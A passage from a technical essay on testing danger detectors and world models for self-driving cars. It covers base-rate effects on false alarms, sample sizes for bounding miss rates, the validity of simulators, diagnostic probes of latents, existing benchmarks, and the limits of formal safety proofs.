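Overall accuracy has a similar weakness. Suppose a detector catches 90% of dangerous moments and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The table compares its results on the road, where one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, with its results on a balanced test set.

| | On the road | Balanced test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moments | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous moments | 100 | 5,000 |
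| Correct alarms | 90 | 4,500 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 98.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 94.5% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but on the road more than 99% of its alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would be more accurate there, at 99.99%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.009%.

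Balanced test sets are common because dangerous clips are hard to find. In *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025) describe how annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of dashcam videos to produce a public set of 750 dangerous and 750 normal ones. On the challenge's test set, BADAS-2.0 wrongly flagged 4.6% of safe clips. At that rate, a detector that checked the road only once every ten seconds would raise about 17 false alarms an hour. Ordinary driving might produce fewer, because Nexar's cameras save a video after hard braking or sudden acceleration, so even the safe clips are not typical.

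Counting moments also exaggerates how many separate decisions a detector makes. Suppose each moment in the example lasts a second and each dangerous event lasts five. The million moments cover 278 hours and 20 events, or one event every 14 hours, which is closer to the frequency of near misses than of crashes. A recall of 90% by moment could mean that the detector caught 18 events completely and missed two, or that it caught part of all 20. Its recall by event would be 90% in the first case and 100% in the second.

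False alarms cluster too. If each one lasts ten seconds, perhaps because a parked lorry looks threatening until the car has passed it, the 9,999 false moments amount to about 1,000 separate alarms. With 18 events caught, about 1.8% of the alarms are correct. If each false alarm lasts only a second, the share is 0.2%. Grouping by event better reflects what a passenger would experience, but nearly all the alarms are still false because dangerous events are so rare.

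Researchers also have to decide how early an alarm can come and still count, because an alarm that never stops will precede every crash. In *BADAS*, Goldshmidt and colleagues report that older detectors appeared to warn of crashes 9 to 10 seconds ahead, which they call physically implausible. They consider BADAS's own 3 to 5 seconds more realistic. But in Nexar's public dataset, attentive people could recognize the danger only 1.6 seconds before the event on average, so some of BADAS's early warnings may also have been false alarms that happened to precede a crash.

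### How many dangerous cases a test needs

If a model misses a share p of dangerous cases, its chance of missing none of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 cases, this chance falls to 5% when p is 0.00994, so if the model misses none of them, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most about 1%. With no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

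The test cases have to be independent. Moura and colleagues cut the challenge's 1,344 test clips from 568 videos, taking up to three clips from each dangerous video. If half the videos were dangerous, as in the public set, the 672 dangerous clips show about 284 separate events. The reduction is larger in the Wisconsin dummy trials, where the neutral world model's 30 correct decisions to brake came from only six trials. If each trial counts as one case, the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%.

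A low overall miss rate can also hide a high one for a particular danger. If only ten of the 300 cases involve animals, a model that misses none of those ten could still miss up to 26% of animal cases in general.

The limit applies only to dangers drawn from the tested population. Nexar's public set includes only cars and trucks, and only impacts at the front of the filming car. A perfect score on it would therefore provide no statistical limit for pedestrians, cyclists or animals. If the test covers 90% of the dangers a car will meet, and the model misses 1% of those but half of the rest, its overall miss rate is 5.9%. The conformal limits that Mootz and colleagues calculated for their maze have the same restriction.

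Simulation can easily supply thousands of cases, but the 3/n limit then applies only to simulated dangers. Researchers have to compare simulated outcomes with real ones before applying the limit to real roads. *ProWorld* (2026) makes this comparison for 12 combinations of robot policy and task. The correlation between simulated and real success rates varied widely by simulator. It was 0.95 for ProWorld, 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World.

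A simulator's success rates can correlate strongly with real ones and still be too high. Before the ProWorld team added failures to the training data, the correlation was already 0.93, but their fitted line predicted that a policy that never succeeded in reality would succeed 18% of the time in simulation. Adding failures cut this to 11% and raised the correlation only to 0.95. A safety test therefore needs to report the size and direction of a simulator's errors as well as the correlation.

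### A test that locates the failure

Outcome scores show that a danger was missed, but not whether the sensor, the encoder, the dynamics model or the classifier was at fault. A test to find out could start with two scenes that are identical except that a pedestrian steps off the kerb as the car approaches in one and stays on it in the other. The model predicts what happens in each scene if the car holds its speed and if it brakes in time. Only one of the four combinations ends in a collision, the one where the pedestrian steps off and the car holds its speed. A model that predicts a collision for every pedestrian, or ignores the car's action, will get at least one combination wrong.

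Researchers would then look for the difference between the scenes at each stage. The table shows what they should find for each kind of failure.

| Is the danger detectable? | Sensor fails | Encoder fails | Dynamics model fails | Classifier fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the sensor data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In the present latent | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| In the predicted latent | No | No | No | Yes |
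| In the final alarm | No | No | No | No |

The first "no" in a column marks the stage that lost the information about the danger. When the actions are the same, information missing from the present latent can't reappear in the predicted one, so if a probe fails on the present latent but another succeeds on the predicted latent, the first probe was too weak.

The two latents need different probes. One has to detect from the present latent whether the pedestrian is stepping out, and the other has to detect from the predicted latent whether the car hits the pedestrian. Researchers should train the second probe on latents encoded from recordings of actual contact, probably with a dummy. A probe trained on the model's own predictions could learn to infer a collision from the pedestrian's approach, even in rollouts where the pedestrian later fades away.

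Researchers can confirm the diagnosis by intervening on the model's latents. To check the dynamics model, they can replace its predicted latent with one encoded from the frame that actually followed. If the classifier then raises an alarm, the error was in the prediction. To check whether the model uses what it encodes, they can take the difference between the latents of the two matched scenes and add it to the latent of the safe one. The rollout should then end in a collision if the vehicle holds its speed, but not if it brakes. Adding a change of the same size that represents a harmless difference, such as a litter bin at the kerb, should not cause a collision.

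*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) raises the problem that individual numbers in a latent may not correspond to anything physical, such as another vehicle's position, and that their roles can change from one training run to the next. Using differences between whole scenes avoids this problem, which arises when the numbers are changed individually.

Finally, the test should report recall and false alarms separately for each type of danger and each level of severity, for example by speed at impact. With ten types, three levels and 300 cases of each combination, it would need 9,000 dangerous scenes and as many safe twins. Most of these scenes would have to be simulated, and the test would also need enough trials with dummies to check the simulator.

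### What existing benchmarks cover

Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (2026) ran the closest existing test in *BADAS-3.0*. Their model takes two seconds of video from a forward camera and proposes six paths for the car. They tested it on 356 pairs of simulated scenes based on European crash-avoidance tests. Each pair has a scene with a hazard and a twin with the hazard removed. They also used 100 real collisions and near misses, and for 89 of these they cut a twin from an earlier part of the same video. A model passes a pair if its chosen path avoids the hazard and it doesn't brake hard or swerve in the twin.

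The twins clearly expose excessive caution. A program that always braked hard avoided the hazard in 98 of the 100 real incidents but failed 93% of the twins. BADAS-3.0 passed 39% of the real pairs, and the best of the other planners passed 18%. The real twins match their incidents less closely than the simulated ones do, because traffic and location can change between the two parts of a video.

Goldshmidt and colleagues also changed some stages separately. Widening the camera's view from 75 to 150 degrees raised the pass rate on simulated pairs from 15.4% to 19.1%, so hazards outside the picture probably caused some of the failures. Training only a component that chooses among the six paths, with the rest of the model frozen, raised the pass rate on real pairs from 20.2% to 39.3%. In the additional pairs it passed, the model had already proposed a safe path but ranked another first. BADAS-3.0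 doesn't predict how the whole scene will change, though, so the test can't evaluate a dynamics model.

Other benchmarks each cover part of this. *VehDyn* has 10,080 simulated configurations, many of which differ in a single factor such as road friction, so it can test whether changing that factor shifts the generated motion in the right direction. But it doesn't score collisions or examine latents. The BADAS-2.0 benchmark reports results for ten groups defined by road user, situation or weather, but not by severity. No published benchmark seems to combine matched scenes, probes on both latents, interventions and scores by severity.

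In their survey, Zeng and Dong want benchmarks to report the risk of collisions, near misses and leaving the road, and they say there are still no standard ways to measure coverage of rare events. They also want researchers to test explanations of a model's decisions by intervening and checking whether its actions change as expected. They stress closed-loop tests, in which the system's own actions determine what it sees next. In one study they cite, driving models with similar prediction errors on recordings had success rates from 20% to 100% in closed-loop tests.

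They propose measuring the mismatch with a Closed-loop Safety Gap:

CSG = F − S

F is a score from 0 to 1 for prediction quality on recordings, and S is 1 minus the collision rate divided by the route's complexity. A model with F = 0.9 and S = 0.6 has a gap of 0.3 between the two, which is a useful warning that its prediction score overstates how well it drives. But a model that scores 0.5 on both has no gap and drives worse. S also averages over every kind of collision, so a model could hit every cyclist it meets and still score well if cyclists are rare on the route.

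### What a formal guarantee would cover

These measurements also limit what a mathematical proof of safety can establish. In the guaranteed-safe designs that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, a proof that the system avoids "collision" covers only the collisions that a learned classifier detects. On the road,

P(collision) ≤ P(detected collision) + P(undetected collision)

If the dynamics model is accurate, the proof can make the first term on the right very small, but it doesn't change the second. Suppose the classifier detects 99% of real collisions, which is about what a perfect record on 300 cases would support, and the car avoids all of those. Human drivers crash about once in 17,000 hours by the older estimate. If the car has the remaining 1% of collisions as often as human drivers do, it will crash once in 1.7 million hours. Even a proof that limits detected collisions to one in a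 billion hours can't lower that rate. The actual rate could be higher, because nothing steers the planner away from collisions that the classifier misses.

Zou writes that a vehicle may be safe only in the visibility and with the sensors for which engineers validated it, so it has to keep checking that those conditions still hold.

Supporters of guaranteed-safe designs can reply that a proof need not rely on the learned model alone. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for model error, which is a sound start, but someone must still show that ε, the chance of an error per step, is small enough. To guarantee 99.9% safety over 1,000 steps, ε must be at most one in a million. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million independent, error-free steps in the kinds of situation the system will meet.

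Conservative assumptions can reduce reliance on accurate predictions. Seo and Bajcsy's LUCID, for instance, plans for the worst plausible outcome instead of the average one. The verifier could likewise assume that anyone standing near the kerb might step out. It would then need data on where people are, but not predictions of what they intend to do.

Explicit physics can cover another part. *VehDyn* checks generated motion against the limit that tyre grip places on acceleration, and the same limit gives the shortest possible stopping distance:

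d = v² / (2μg)

Here v is the car's speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.7 for a dry road and μ = 0.1 for ice, the formula gives roughly the stopping distances in the earlier braking example. A verifier that doesn't rely on the latent to represent ice could assume the lower friction whenever ice is possible. A car 40 metres from a pedestrian could then travel at no more than about 20 miles an hour, even before allowing for reaction time.

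The formula still requires the pedestrian's position, which usually comes from a learned system. Treating every solid object that lidar detects ahead as an obstacle would make the proof less dependent on that system. No comparably simple formula connects what a camera records to a burn or concussion, so a proof that a household robot will not cause these injuries would depend much more on a learned classifier.
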